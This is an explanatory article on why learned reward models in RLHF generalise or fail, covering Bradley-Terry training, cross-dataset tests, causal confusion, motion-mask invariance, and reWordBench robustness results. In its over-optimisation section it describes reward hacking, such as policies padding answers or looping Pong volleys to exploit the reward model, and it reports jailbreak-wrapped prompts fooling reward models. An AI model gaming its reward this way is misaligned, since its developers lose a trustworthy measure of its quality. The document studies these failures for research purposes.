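# What makes learned reward models generalise: robustness, invariance and attention to important regions

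## Reward models and what it means for them to generalise

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a response, an image or a stretch of behaviour. Researchers train it to agree with human judgements, then use its scores to train or select another system, called the policy, such as a chatbot that writes answers or a program that moves a robot arm. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it suits goals that people can recognise more easily than define. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. It is hard to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to score how well it scrambled the egg, but most people can watch two attempts and say which went better.

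*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this last step, the reward model's scores replace human judgments. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment; for the rest, the agent had only the reward model's scores. So a reward model is useful only if it generalises, which means that it scores inputs correctly even when they were not in its training data.

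### From comparisons to a score

The training data are usually preference pairs: two responses, or two stretches of behaviour, with a label saying which one a person preferred. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. The reward model still has to output a score for each item on its own, and a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two. It treats the probability that a person prefers A to B as a logistic function of the difference in reward:

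$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the person actually made, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

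Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the human choice is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, and the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of about 1.31. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. If training widens the gap to 3, the loss drops to about 0.05, and the pair has little further influence on the network.

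Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the pair equally well. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 0.8 on one question therefore cannot be compared with a score of 0.8 on another. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) extends this point to models that score text together with images. The labels also reveal only part of why a rater chose an answer. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a caveat. That label does not show how much the rater values caution or brevity, or what the same rater would say about two longer answers. The network has to infer this from other pairs, and it is extrapolating when it scores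 answers outside their range.

### Two settings and one design

In the language setting, the reward model takes a prompt and a response as input. *InstructGPT*, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, established the usual design. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the developers removed a language model's final layer, which turns internal activations into predictions of the next word, and trained the network to output a single number instead. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 preference pairs per prompt.

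In the agent setting, the reward model takes behaviour as input, often as images. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of play, each under two seconds long. Their reward network took four successive frames, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and passed them through four convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image) and a layer of 64 units to produce a single number, the reward for that step. Each clip covers 25 steps, and the sum of their rewards goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The person judges the clip as a whole, so the label doesn't identify which frame, or which part of a frame, led to that judgement.

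*A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Kambhampati, 2023) works in this second setting, with images of a car climbing out of a valley, a four-legged robot walking and a robot arm sweeping a puck. The more recent *Robometer* (2026) is a general-purpose reward model for robots that also learns from comparisons of behaviour.

Both kinds of network end in the same way. Just before the output sits a vector of activations, the representation, which holds whatever the earlier layers have extracted from the input: 64 numbers in the Atari network, several thousand in a typical language model. In a language model it is normally the vector at the last token, the last word or word-piece of the response. A linear layer multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language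 Model Alignment* (2025) writes this as an inner product, $r = w \cdot h$, with $h$ for the representation and $w$ for the weights. (This is an explicit reward model; an implicit one, as Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, uses the term, has no separate scoring network, and the reward comes out of the probabilities that a language model gives to responses.)

Suppose the representation has just two numbers, one measuring how accurate an answer is and the other how long it is, with weights 1 and 0.75. An answer with representation (0.9, 0.4) gets a reward of $0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2$, and an answer with (0.2, 0) gets 0.2, as in the example above. Of the difference of 1 between these rewards, 0.7 comes from accuracy and 0.3 from length.

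Now suppose the person preferred the first answer purely for its accuracy. A gradient step on the loss changes the weights by an amount proportional to

$$(1 - p)\,(h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability of the human choice. Here that is $0.27 \times (0.7, 0.4)$, so both weights go up, the one on length included. The loss has no access to the reason for the preference. It strengthens every feature on which the preferred item happened to be ahead, and only other pairs, in which the shorter answer wins, can push the weight on length back down. Real representations do not come with one labelled number per feature, and training usually changes the earlier layers as well as the weights. (Researchers do sometimes freeze everything except the last layer, as in the experiments of *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*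 (2026), to study it in isolation.) The basic problem is the same either way.

### Three tests of generalisation

The easiest test is to hold back some preference pairs from the dataset and count how often the reward model scores the preferred item higher. This share is the ranking accuracy, and guessing gives 50%. Because the held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, this is called in-distribution accuracy. High accuracy shows that the model has done more than memorise, but not whether it relies on the right features, because any accidental regularity in the source also appears in the held-out pairs.

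A harder test uses pairs from another dataset, with different prompts, writers or annotators. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one of three helpfulness datasets and tested them on the other two. HelpSteer3 contains graded preferences from several annotators, Anthropic Helpful contains either-or human choices, and UltraFeedback derives its preferences from ratings by the language model GPT-4. The table gives the ranking accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on each dataset's own labels.

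| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Every model does best on its own source. The largest fall is from 79.3% to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, but not all 18 points should be attributed to poor generalisation. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there, so nearly seven of those points seem to reflect a harder or noisier test. The other 12 or so come from training on a different source, and they too combine different effects. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the two groups of annotators may have wanted different things. Le and colleagues say that their experiments do not separate these causes. A low score on pairs from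 another source can mean that the reward model has learned quirks of its training data, or that the new annotators disagree with the old ones.

Ranking accuracy is also a fairly lenient measure. *RMGAP* (2026) adds a stricter one, which counts a success only if the reward model ranks the preferred response above every alternative. With three alternatives and independent errors, a model with 80% pairwise accuracy would do this only about 51% of the time. Real errors are not independent, so this figure is a rough guide. The stricter measure is relevant because many people use reward models to pick the best of several candidates.

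The third test is to train a policy on the reward and measure how good the policy is. People can judge the result, or, in a simulated task, the experimenters can score it with a true reward that they kept hidden during training. This test comes closest to what a reward model is for, but it takes a lot of resources and a bad result is ambiguous. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, point out that when a policy fails, either the reward was wrong or the reinforcement learning maximised it poorly, and they argue for examining the reward directly.

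*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tells the two apart by checking whether the learned reward scores the failed policy above a policy that does the task properly. If it does, the reward is at fault. This happened with a simulated arm that should reach a target, even though the reward model ranked 96.6% of test pairs correctly. However, *ResponseRank* (2025) reports other control tasks in which more accurate reward models generally led to better policies.

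### Why training a policy shifts the inputs

The first two tests use fixed sets of pairs. A policy in training changes in response to the reward model's scores, and its new behaviour becomes the reward model's new input. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whether the score is high because the behaviour is good or because the reward model overrates it.

For language models this can be made fairly exact. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the policy they started with, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Zhao derives the policy that is optimal under this penalty: for a prompt $x$ it produces response $y$ with probability proportional to

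$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If we write the reward as true quality plus an error, $r = q + \varepsilon$, the exponential splits into two factors, one of which is $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. If two responses have equal quality but the reward model overrates one of them by 1, training with $\beta = 0.5$ multiplies the odds of the overrated response against the other by $e^2$, about 7. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, the factor is $e^4$, about 55. So an error on responses that are rare in the training data can come to dominate the policy's behaviour, even though it hardly affects average accuracy.

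The result is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The policy is trained so heavily against the reward model that the score keeps rising while true quality falls. In Zhao's example, raters often prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out qualifications, so the reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality and the policy learns to pad its answers. Christiano and colleagues saw another case in the game of Pong. When they collected all their comparisons at the beginning of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless repetitive volleys. Their remedy was to keep asking people for new comparisons as the policy changed, so that the labels covered its new behaviour. The penalty instead limits how much the policy can change.

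### The brake light

A reward model can fit its data very well and still rely on the wrong feature. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced an example of this problem in a policy that imitates a human driver. The policy sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings very well but is useless on the road because the light is an effect of braking. Michaud and colleagues restate the example for a reward model, which learns to reward braking when the light is on.

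Raters might compare pairs of clips, filmed from the driver's seat, in which a pedestrian steps into the road. They prefer the clips in which the car brakes. The brake indicator light is on in all of those clips and off in all the others. A reward of 1 when the light is on and 0 otherwise ranks every pair correctly, and so does a reward for slowing down when someone is in the way. The light is a spurious feature because it correlates with the raters' preferences but doesn't cause them. It is also easier to detect than a pedestrian, because it is a few pixels in a fixed place, whereas pedestrians vary.

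Both rewards score 100% on new pairs from the same recordings, so those pairs don't distinguish them. Pairs from a car without the light do, because the first reward then gives both clips the same score. So do pairs in which one driver brakes for no reason on an empty road, because the first reward then picks the wrong clip. The fault is worst when a policy is trained on the first reward. The policy controls the brake, and the brake controls the light, so it can collect the full reward at every moment by keeping the brake pressed. The light was linked to good driving in the recordings only because people braked for a reason.

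Some evidence suggests that real systems behave like this, though it comes from imitation policies rather than reward models. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulation in which one policy also received the car's recent path, which reveals what the driver has just been doing. It predicted held-out human driving better than a policy without that information (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but had about twice as many collisions when it drove. In their own experiments, they displayed the previous action as a small symbol on the Pong screen. The policy given the symbol also did better on held-out data but worse in play.

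In the original example, covering the dashboard fixes the problem. Christiano and colleagues similarly painted over the score display in their Atari experiments so that the reward model could not infer the reward from it. Covering part of the image works only if someone knows beforehand which part will mislead the network.

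## The claim that a good reward model is robust, invariant and focused

Verma and Kambhampati looked for a way to stop a reward model from relying on misleading parts of an image without anyone having to identify those parts beforehand. Their method treats the parts of each frame that have just moved as important, and trains the reward model to give the same reward when the rest of the frame changes. They justify this by arguing that robustness is "a key indicator for generalization of the learned rewards", and that a good reward model should also be invariant to changes in unimportant regions and focus on important ones, with that focus visible in its representation.

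Verma and Kambhampati try to meet all these requirements with a single technique. But the requirements rest on separate premises, and a reward model can meet some without meeting others.

### Taking the claim apart

Robustness alone is easy to achieve. A reward model that gives every frame a reward of 0.5 gives the same output under any perturbation, but it cannot rank anything. Guan, Verma and Kambhampati (2020), in *Explanation Augmented Feedback in Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, warned that a network can reduce a closely related training loss to zero by giving every state the same value, so they kept the weight on that loss low. Robustness can therefore indicate generalisation only in a model that also ranks preference pairs well, and whether it does even then is an empirical question.

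The claim that a good reward model is invariant to unimportant regions is almost true by definition, because a region is unimportant if the right reward doesn't depend on it. Finding those regions is the hard part. Inputs after training also change in ways that the training inputs didn't, so a network that has learned to ignore a blurred background may still react to a new background.

Focus concerns which inputs the reward responds to. The reward for braking whenever the brake light is on ignores the sky, the buildings and the parked cars, so it is invariant to nearly everything that doesn't matter, but it also ignores the pedestrian. Training a network to ignore irrelevant features leaves it fewer features to rely on, but it can still rely on a wrong one.

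The claim about the representation is even stronger. Suppose the representation holds two numbers, a car's distance from its goal and the brightness of the background, and the last layer gives them weights of −1 and 0. The reward ignores the background, but the representation still includes it. Testing whether the network's internal representation is focused therefore requires examining the activations as well as the rewards.

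### From moving pixels to a training loss

The method starts with two successive frames, $I_{t-1}$ and $I_t$. The mask $M$ is 1 at every pixel whose value differs between them and 0 everywhere else. (Verma and Kambhampati's full definition compares a frame with every frame that could have come just before it, and marks a pixel if any of these comparisons shows a difference. Collecting all those predecessors would take a lot of exploration and storage, so they use only the frame that actually came before.)

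A Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, then softens the part of the frame outside the mask. Verma and Kambhampati chose blurring because it preserves texture and needs no extra information, whereas swapping background objects would require it. Blurring every frame of a clip except the first gives an augmented trajectory with the same behaviour but a less sharp background. Using different blur strengths gives several augmented trajectories per clip.

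The reward model scores the original clip and the augmented ones frame by frame. If $R(\tau)$ is the list of rewards for the original clip and $R(\tau_\sigma)$ the list after a blur of strength $\sigma$, the invariance loss is the distance between the lists, averaged over the set $G$ of blur strengths:

$$L_I(\tau) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\sigma \in G} \lVert R(\tau) - R(\tau_\sigma) \rVert_2 .$$

Suppose three frames get rewards of 1, 2 and 2, and after blurring they get 1, 1.7 and 1.6. The differences are 0, 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. Verma and Kambhampati add this to the cross-entropy loss, which is the Bradley-Terry loss under another name, with a weight of 0.6:

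$$L_{\text{reward}} = L_{CE} + 0.6\, L_I .$$

The mismatch therefore adds 0.3 to the total, about as much as a preference pair adds when the model gives the human choice a probability of 0.73.

The augmented trajectories enter the cross-entropy loss too. Each labelled pair comes back in blurred versions with the same label, so the blur affects training in two ways. The labels only require the preferred clip to keep the higher total, while the invariance loss asks every single frame to keep its reward. (Researchers use a similar recipe for text, with paraphrases in place of blurred frames.)

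### A five-pixel example

For example, an image might have five pixels, with a car at the second and a flag at the fifth. The person prefers clips in which the car gets closer to the flag. When the car moves one pixel to the right, the frame [0,1,0,0,1] becomes [0,0,1,0,1]. Only the second and third pixels have changed, so the mask is [0,1,1,0,0]. It covers the car's old and new positions but omits the flag, on which the reward depends. Under the full definition, the mask would grow to [0,1,1,1,0], because the car could also have arrived from the fourth pixel, but it would still omit the flag.

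How much harm this does depends on whether the flag is always in the same place. If it is, the reward model can learn to give higher rewards further to the right, and ignoring the flag does no harm. If the flag is sometimes on the left, the same car position should get a high reward in one episode and a low one in another, but a reward model that ignores the flag gives it the same reward in both. A reward model trained with a fixed flag could therefore appear perfect in tests that keep the flag there and still give wrong rewards when the flag is moved.

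The next step is to blur the frame, and here Verma and Kambhampati's text and their equation disagree. In the text, they perturb the pixels that are not important. Equation 5 lacks a closing bracket, and with the bracket in the natural place it is

$$\phi(I) = I \odot (1 - M) + \mathcal{G}(I) \odot M,$$

where $\mathcal{G}(I)$ is the blurred frame and $\odot$ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. Where something has moved, $M$ is 1, the first term vanishes and the blurred pixel remains. Where nothing has moved, the original pixel remains. So the equation blurs the moving parts. (The only other sensible place for the bracket also leaves the still pixels as they were.) The table shows both versions for a simple blur that gives a pixel a weight of ½ and each of its neighbours ¼, and treats everything beyond the edges as 0.

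| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 (flag) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous frame | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Current frame | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole frame blurred | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Equation as printed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Method as the text describes it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the version the text describes, the car stays sharp and the flag fades from 1 to 0.5. A reward that depends on the brightness of the fifth pixel now changes between the original and the augmented frame, so the invariance loss pushes the network to rely on that pixel less. The reward model learns to follow the car and ignore what stands still, as intended, but it also wrongly discounts the flag. It can still use the flag's rough position instead of its sharp outline to reduce the loss, because a blurred flag on the right looks different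 from a blurred flag on the left. Stronger blurring makes this harder.

In the printed version, the flag stays sharp and the car is blurred. This would teach the reward model that the car's exact position hardly matters, but it would not teach it to ignore the background, which is identical in both frames. This training might still help a little by making the reward less sensitive to small differences in position, but it is nearly the opposite of what Verma and Kambhampati intended.

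The formula comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* by Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017). To find which parts of the screen a game-playing network relied on, they blurred one small patch at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. Their mask marks the patch to blur, so the formula is correct for their purpose. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020) reused it in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* with a mask that marks the relevant regions, which reverses its effect. Their shorter workshop paper had stated that the inverse of the mask, ¬M, gives the image with blurred irrelevant regions, but the longer paper omits this, and the 2023 equation follows the longer paper. Verma and Kambhampati's poster, *State Augmentation Based Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, again has the irrelevant parts modified. The most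 likely explanation for the mismatch is that a negation sign was left out of the write-up and the experiments blurred the still regions, although nothing in the publications rules out the other reading.

### When movement and importance come apart

The problem with the flag also arises in Sweep-Into, one of the tasks on which Verma and Kambhampati tested the method. In this task, a robot arm has to push a puck into a goal. The puck lies still until the arm touches it, so the mask omits it until then. If the puck reaches the goal and everything stops, the mask is empty, and the method as described in the text blurs the whole frame just when the reward should be highest. Comparing the frame with all possible predecessors would restore the puck to the mask but still leave out the goal.

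On the poster, Verma and Kambhampati state the idea more cautiously, as a hypothesis for tasks such as locomotion and robotic manipulation. They describe the regions that change as "at least a subset" of the important content. If those regions are only a subset, some important content lies outside the mask, and the method trains the reward model to disregard it.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studies a task in which a robot arm delivers a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person, following instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". The reward model receives 19 numbers, of which twelve give the position and orientation of the arm and seven give the fixed positions of the person, the laptop and the table. A motion mask would discard all seven, including the position of the laptop that the arm is supposed to avoid.

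Hwang and colleagues used almost the same kind of loss, which penalises any change in the reward when random noise alters an irrelevant number. They used a language model to make masks that keep only the numbers relevant to each instruction. In one test with clear instructions, the masks kept every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers they kept were irrelevant. They then used the learned rewards to choose among recorded movements of a real arm. The gap between the chosen movements and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than when the reward model received the instruction without a mask, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. They also added noise to the irrelevant numbers and confirmed that the rewards varied less. Their reward models learned from demonstrations instead of preference pairs, but this is good evidence that invariance helps when the choice of what to ignore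 is sound.

One of their comparisons suggests that the motion mask could help even if it is sometimes wrong. When the masks came from the language model, deleting the supposedly irrelevant numbers worked badly, but the penalty still helped. A penalty only discourages the network from using a feature, so the network can still learn from the training data to use one that was wrongly masked. In the five-pixel example, enough labelled pairs with the flag in different places could teach the reward model to use the flag despite the invariance loss.

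Motion can also mislead by marking things that move but don't matter. The brake light changes in the frame where it comes on, so a motion mask would count it as important. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) presents a harsher case, placing a simulated running cheetah in front of a complicated background that depends only on the agent's previous action and the time elapsed. A mask of changed pixels would include that background along with the cheetah. The experiments concern policies and world models (networks that predict what the agent will see next), not reward models, but they show how strong the distraction can be. DreamerV3, an agent that learns through a world model, reproduced the background accurately but failed to reproduce the cheetah. DrQv2, which learns to process images as part of learning to act, lost some performance but otherwise coped well.

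Verma later tried a different automatic measure of importance. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) trained a world model to predict the future and treated the moments that received the most attention weight in its predictions as the important ones. They then encouraged the reward model to give those moments a larger share of a clip's total reward. On average, the resulting policies collected 20% more reward on robot-arm tasks and 15% more on locomotion tasks than policies trained with the comparison methods. The method identifies important moments but does not identify which part of each image matters.

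### The tests against PEBBLE

Verma and Kambhampati compared their method with Lee, Smith and Abbeel's *PEBBLE* (2021). A PEBBLE agent first explores without any reward for the task, seeking states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first clips it shows to a teacher are varied. The reward model then trains on the teacher's comparisons. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all the agent's past experience so the agent can keep learning from it. Verma and Kambhampati kept this procedure, gave the reward model images as input, and added the augmented trajectories and the invariance loss.

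Verma and Kambhampati used 1,000 labels for the car in the valley (Mountain Car), 1,000 for the four-legged robot (Quadruped-Walk) and 10,000 for Sweep-Into. A program, rather than people, compared the clips using each task's built-in reward function, which also scored the trained policies. The new method did better than PEBBLE on all three tasks, with the largest gains early in training. They present these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, and call the investigation preliminary.

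The results support the method as a way to get more out of a limited number of labels, but they offer much less support for the general claim about reward models. The method changes several things at once, and no ablation (a test that removes one component at a time) separates their effects. The extra blurred pairs might have produced the gain without any invariance loss, and blurring random regions might have worked as well as blurring the still ones. The early gains are also consistent with a benefit from extra training data, which should help most when labels are scarce. Verma and Kambhampati also never measured the representation, or which regions the reward responded to, so they didn't test the premise about focus.

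They also didn't change the scenery between training and testing. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test on Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks that includes Sweep-Into. The researchers kept the labelled clips the same and changed the lighting, appearance or background of the unlabelled ones, in some cases by playing a moving video behind the robot. Performance stayed strong in every setting. The method takes its representation from a pretrained video model and has no motion mask, so at least this kind of robustness doesn't require one.

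### Regions marked by people

Experiments by Guan and colleagues, published at NeurIPS in 2021, fill some of these gaps. In their method, EXPAND, a person judges an action as good or bad and draws boxes around the objects that matter for the decision. The boxes can include things that never move, such as the destination in a simple taxi game. EXPAND then blurs everything outside the boxes. It trains a Q-network, which estimates how much future reward each action will bring, so the results apply to reward models only by analogy. In their slides, Guan and colleagues call EXPAND's invariance loss "an inverse of perturbation-based Explainable RL". Greydanus and colleagues blurred a region to measure how much a network relied on it, while this loss pushes the network's reliance on unmarked regions towards zero.

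In the taxi game and in Pong, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with about 35% less experience and feedback. On the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, it only matched a version that learned from the good-or-bad judgements alone. In these tests, a program gave the feedback instead of a person. In a smaller trial on a driving game, three graduate students supplied the judgements and boxes, and EXPAND again did better than the version without boxes.

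Guan and colleagues also ran the comparisons that the 2023 study lacks. Blurring the whole image did not help, and in some tasks it made performance worse, so the choice of region mattered. Using the blurred images only in the invariance loss or only as extra training examples improved on the version without boxes, and doing both worked best. They gave the invariance loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.6 in the later study. In the workshop paper, they also measured focus by scoring how strongly the marked objects affected the network's choice of action. Networks trained with the boxes reached higher scores sooner, though the researchers note that the score is not guaranteed to be strongly linked to performance.

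*Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity* (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2024) measures focus more directly in reward models trained on preference pairs. The study added inputs of pure random noise to five simulated control tasks, including Quadruped-Walk, so that noise made up 70% or 90% of all inputs. Without any information about which inputs are noise, its method, R2N, repeatedly removes the weakest connections from the first layer of the reward model and grows new ones where the training signal is strongest. It does the same to the networks that choose and evaluate the agent's actions.

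When the task was to make a simulated cheetah run, the reward model ended up with significantly more connections to the relevant inputs than to the noise. R2N also improved the final performance of PEBBLE and two related methods on all five tasks. However, when Muslimani and colleagues applied the technique to the reward model alone in the cheetah task, the agent did significantly worse than with the full method. The inputs were lists of numbers, so these experiments don't show whether a reward model would also find the important regions of an image.

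## Robustness: keeping the same judgement when the wording changes

Verma and Kambhampati treated robustness as a sign that a reward model generalises. Robustness is easier to test with text than with images, because people can reword an answer in many ways without changing its meaning, then check whether the reward model still judges it the same way.

### Scores, rankings and confidence

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) first defines robustness in terms of scores. A response $y$ to a prompt $x$ should get about the same reward as its reworded version, so $r(x, y) \approx r(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y})$. In practice, the paper mostly tests rankings, by editing both responses in a pair in the same way and checking whether the better one still scores higher.

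Checking whether rankings change is a fairer test than checking whether scores change, because few edits leave an answer's quality exactly the same. Adding ten quotation marks to each side of an answer doesn't change its meaning, but it looks odd, so a lower score may be right. If both answers in a comparison get the quotation marks, they look equally odd and their order should stay the same.

This test misses some biases, because a policy in training doesn't change all its answers in the same way. A reward model that adds two points to any answer with bullet points would pass a test that puts bullet points in both responses, but a policy trained with it would still learn to use them everywhere. Wu and colleagues also found edits that hardly affected the rankings but changed the scores a lot, and warn that this could make reinforcement learning unstable.

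*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a finer measure, the reward model's confidence, defined as the Bradley-Terry probability that the model gives to the human choice. If an edit lowers this confidence from 0.95 to 0.55, the model still ranks the human choice first, but only narrowly.

### Twenty-eight ways to change an input

reWordBench starts from RewardBench, a widely used set of prompts with a better and a worse response to each, and applies 28 transformations. Some follow fixed templates, such as adding a random web address at the end. Some imitate everyday noise, with typing errors, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. Others suit one kind of task, such as renaming the variables in a Python program. Wu and colleagues tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of December 2024. Seven were classifiers, which output a score, and three were generative,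 meaning language models that read both responses and name the better one.

In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always has its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one always has it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could score well just by favouring boxed answers. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 fell from above 95% to 73%. This was the largest fall among the ten classifiers, and the accuracy of another, InternLM2-20B, did not fall at all. The Skywork model wasn't relying on the box alone, because its accuracy would then have fallen to zero.

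Adding web addresses or quotation marks lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Paraphrasing lowered it more, from 91% to 75% for the Skywork model and from 88% to 80% for InternLM2-20B. The harshest edit added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the incorrect one, and eight of the ten models then did worse than guessing. One 70-billion-parameter generative model fell from 91% to 8% accuracy when a harmful request was wrapped in a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules).

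Wu and colleagues measure robustness by the drop in accuracy, which can hide a model's sensitivity to irrelevant text when that text raises accuracy. QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 70% to 91% when every line of both programs carried the comment "# bad". The comment has no bearing on which program works, so the rise also shows a lack of robustness, but it counts as a negative drop. The edits also changed the models' ranking, and the classifier with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 transformations.

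### Penalising different scores for the same answer

To make reward models more robust, Wu and colleagues use much the same idea as Verma and Kambhampati's invariance loss. They trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with ratings, so the model learns to predict a rating $s$ directly. For each response, a language model wrote a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, and the loss penalises any difference between the two scores:

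$$L = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2, \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

Suppose the rating is 3. Scores of 3.2 for the original and 2.8 for the paraphrase give a loss of $0.04 + 10 \times 0.16 = 1.64$. Scores of 2.5 for both give a loss of only 0.25, although they are further from the rating. The penalty thus favours agreement even when the scores are less accurate. Wu and colleagues compared it with data augmentation, which treats the paraphrase as another training example with the same rating. With augmentation, the losses would be 0.08 and 0.50, so the more accurate scores would have the lower loss.

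The table gives their results on the four parts of RewardBench. Chat Hard contains conversations whose responses differ only subtly, and Reasoning contains code and mathematics. Drops are in percentage points.

| Test set | Training | Original accuracy | Transformed accuracy | Drop from paraphrases | Drop from other edits | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
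| Chat | Data augmentation | 93.0% | 80.8% | 3.1 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Chat | Penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 1.4 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Chat Hard | Data augmentation | 67.5% | 54.6% | 6.8 | 13.3 | 12.9 |
| Chat Hard | Penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 6.4 | 8.9 | 8.7 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Safety | Data augmentation | 79.8% | 72.6% | 2.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
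| Safety | Penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 3.9 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 | 21.9 | 20.7 |
| Reasoning | Data augmentation | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.9 | 19.3 | 18.2 |
| Reasoning | Penalty | 84.9% | 69.1% | 5.5 | 16.6 | 15.8 |

The penalty gives the smallest overall drop on every test set. It was trained only on paraphrases, but its effect extends well beyond them. On Chat Hard and Reasoning, it makes almost no difference on paraphrases, and the improvement comes from the other edits.

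However, a smaller drop does not necessarily mean better judgement, because it can also come from lower accuracy on the original inputs, which fell on all four test sets. On Chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from better accuracy on transformed inputs and 3.1 from worse accuracy on the originals. On Safety, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 78.9% on the originals and from 75.3% to 73.1% on the transformed inputs, so the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals.

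Whether the penalty helps overall depends on the inputs the reward model will receive. On Chat, it lowers the score by 3.1 points on original inputs and raises it by 4.3 on transformed ones, so it improves the average if more than $3.1/(3.1+4.3)$, or about 42%, of real inputs resemble the transformed ones. The threshold is about 35% for Reasoning and 54% for Chat Hard, while for Safety the penalty gives no net gain at any proportion. These thresholds are rough because the transformed inputs include ciphers and misleading comments, which are rare in ordinary use.

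Wu and colleagues consider transformed accuracy a better measure of quality, because a model can score well on the original benchmark by learning quirks like the box. This could explain some of the lost accuracy on Reasoning, but not the result on Safety, which they attribute to the lack of safety examples in HelpSteer2. They also had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses. In a sample of pairs of nearly equal length, a language model judge preferred the penalised model's picks 57% to 58% of the time. So the penalty can help a reward model choose better responses, even though it lowers accuracy on the original benchmark.

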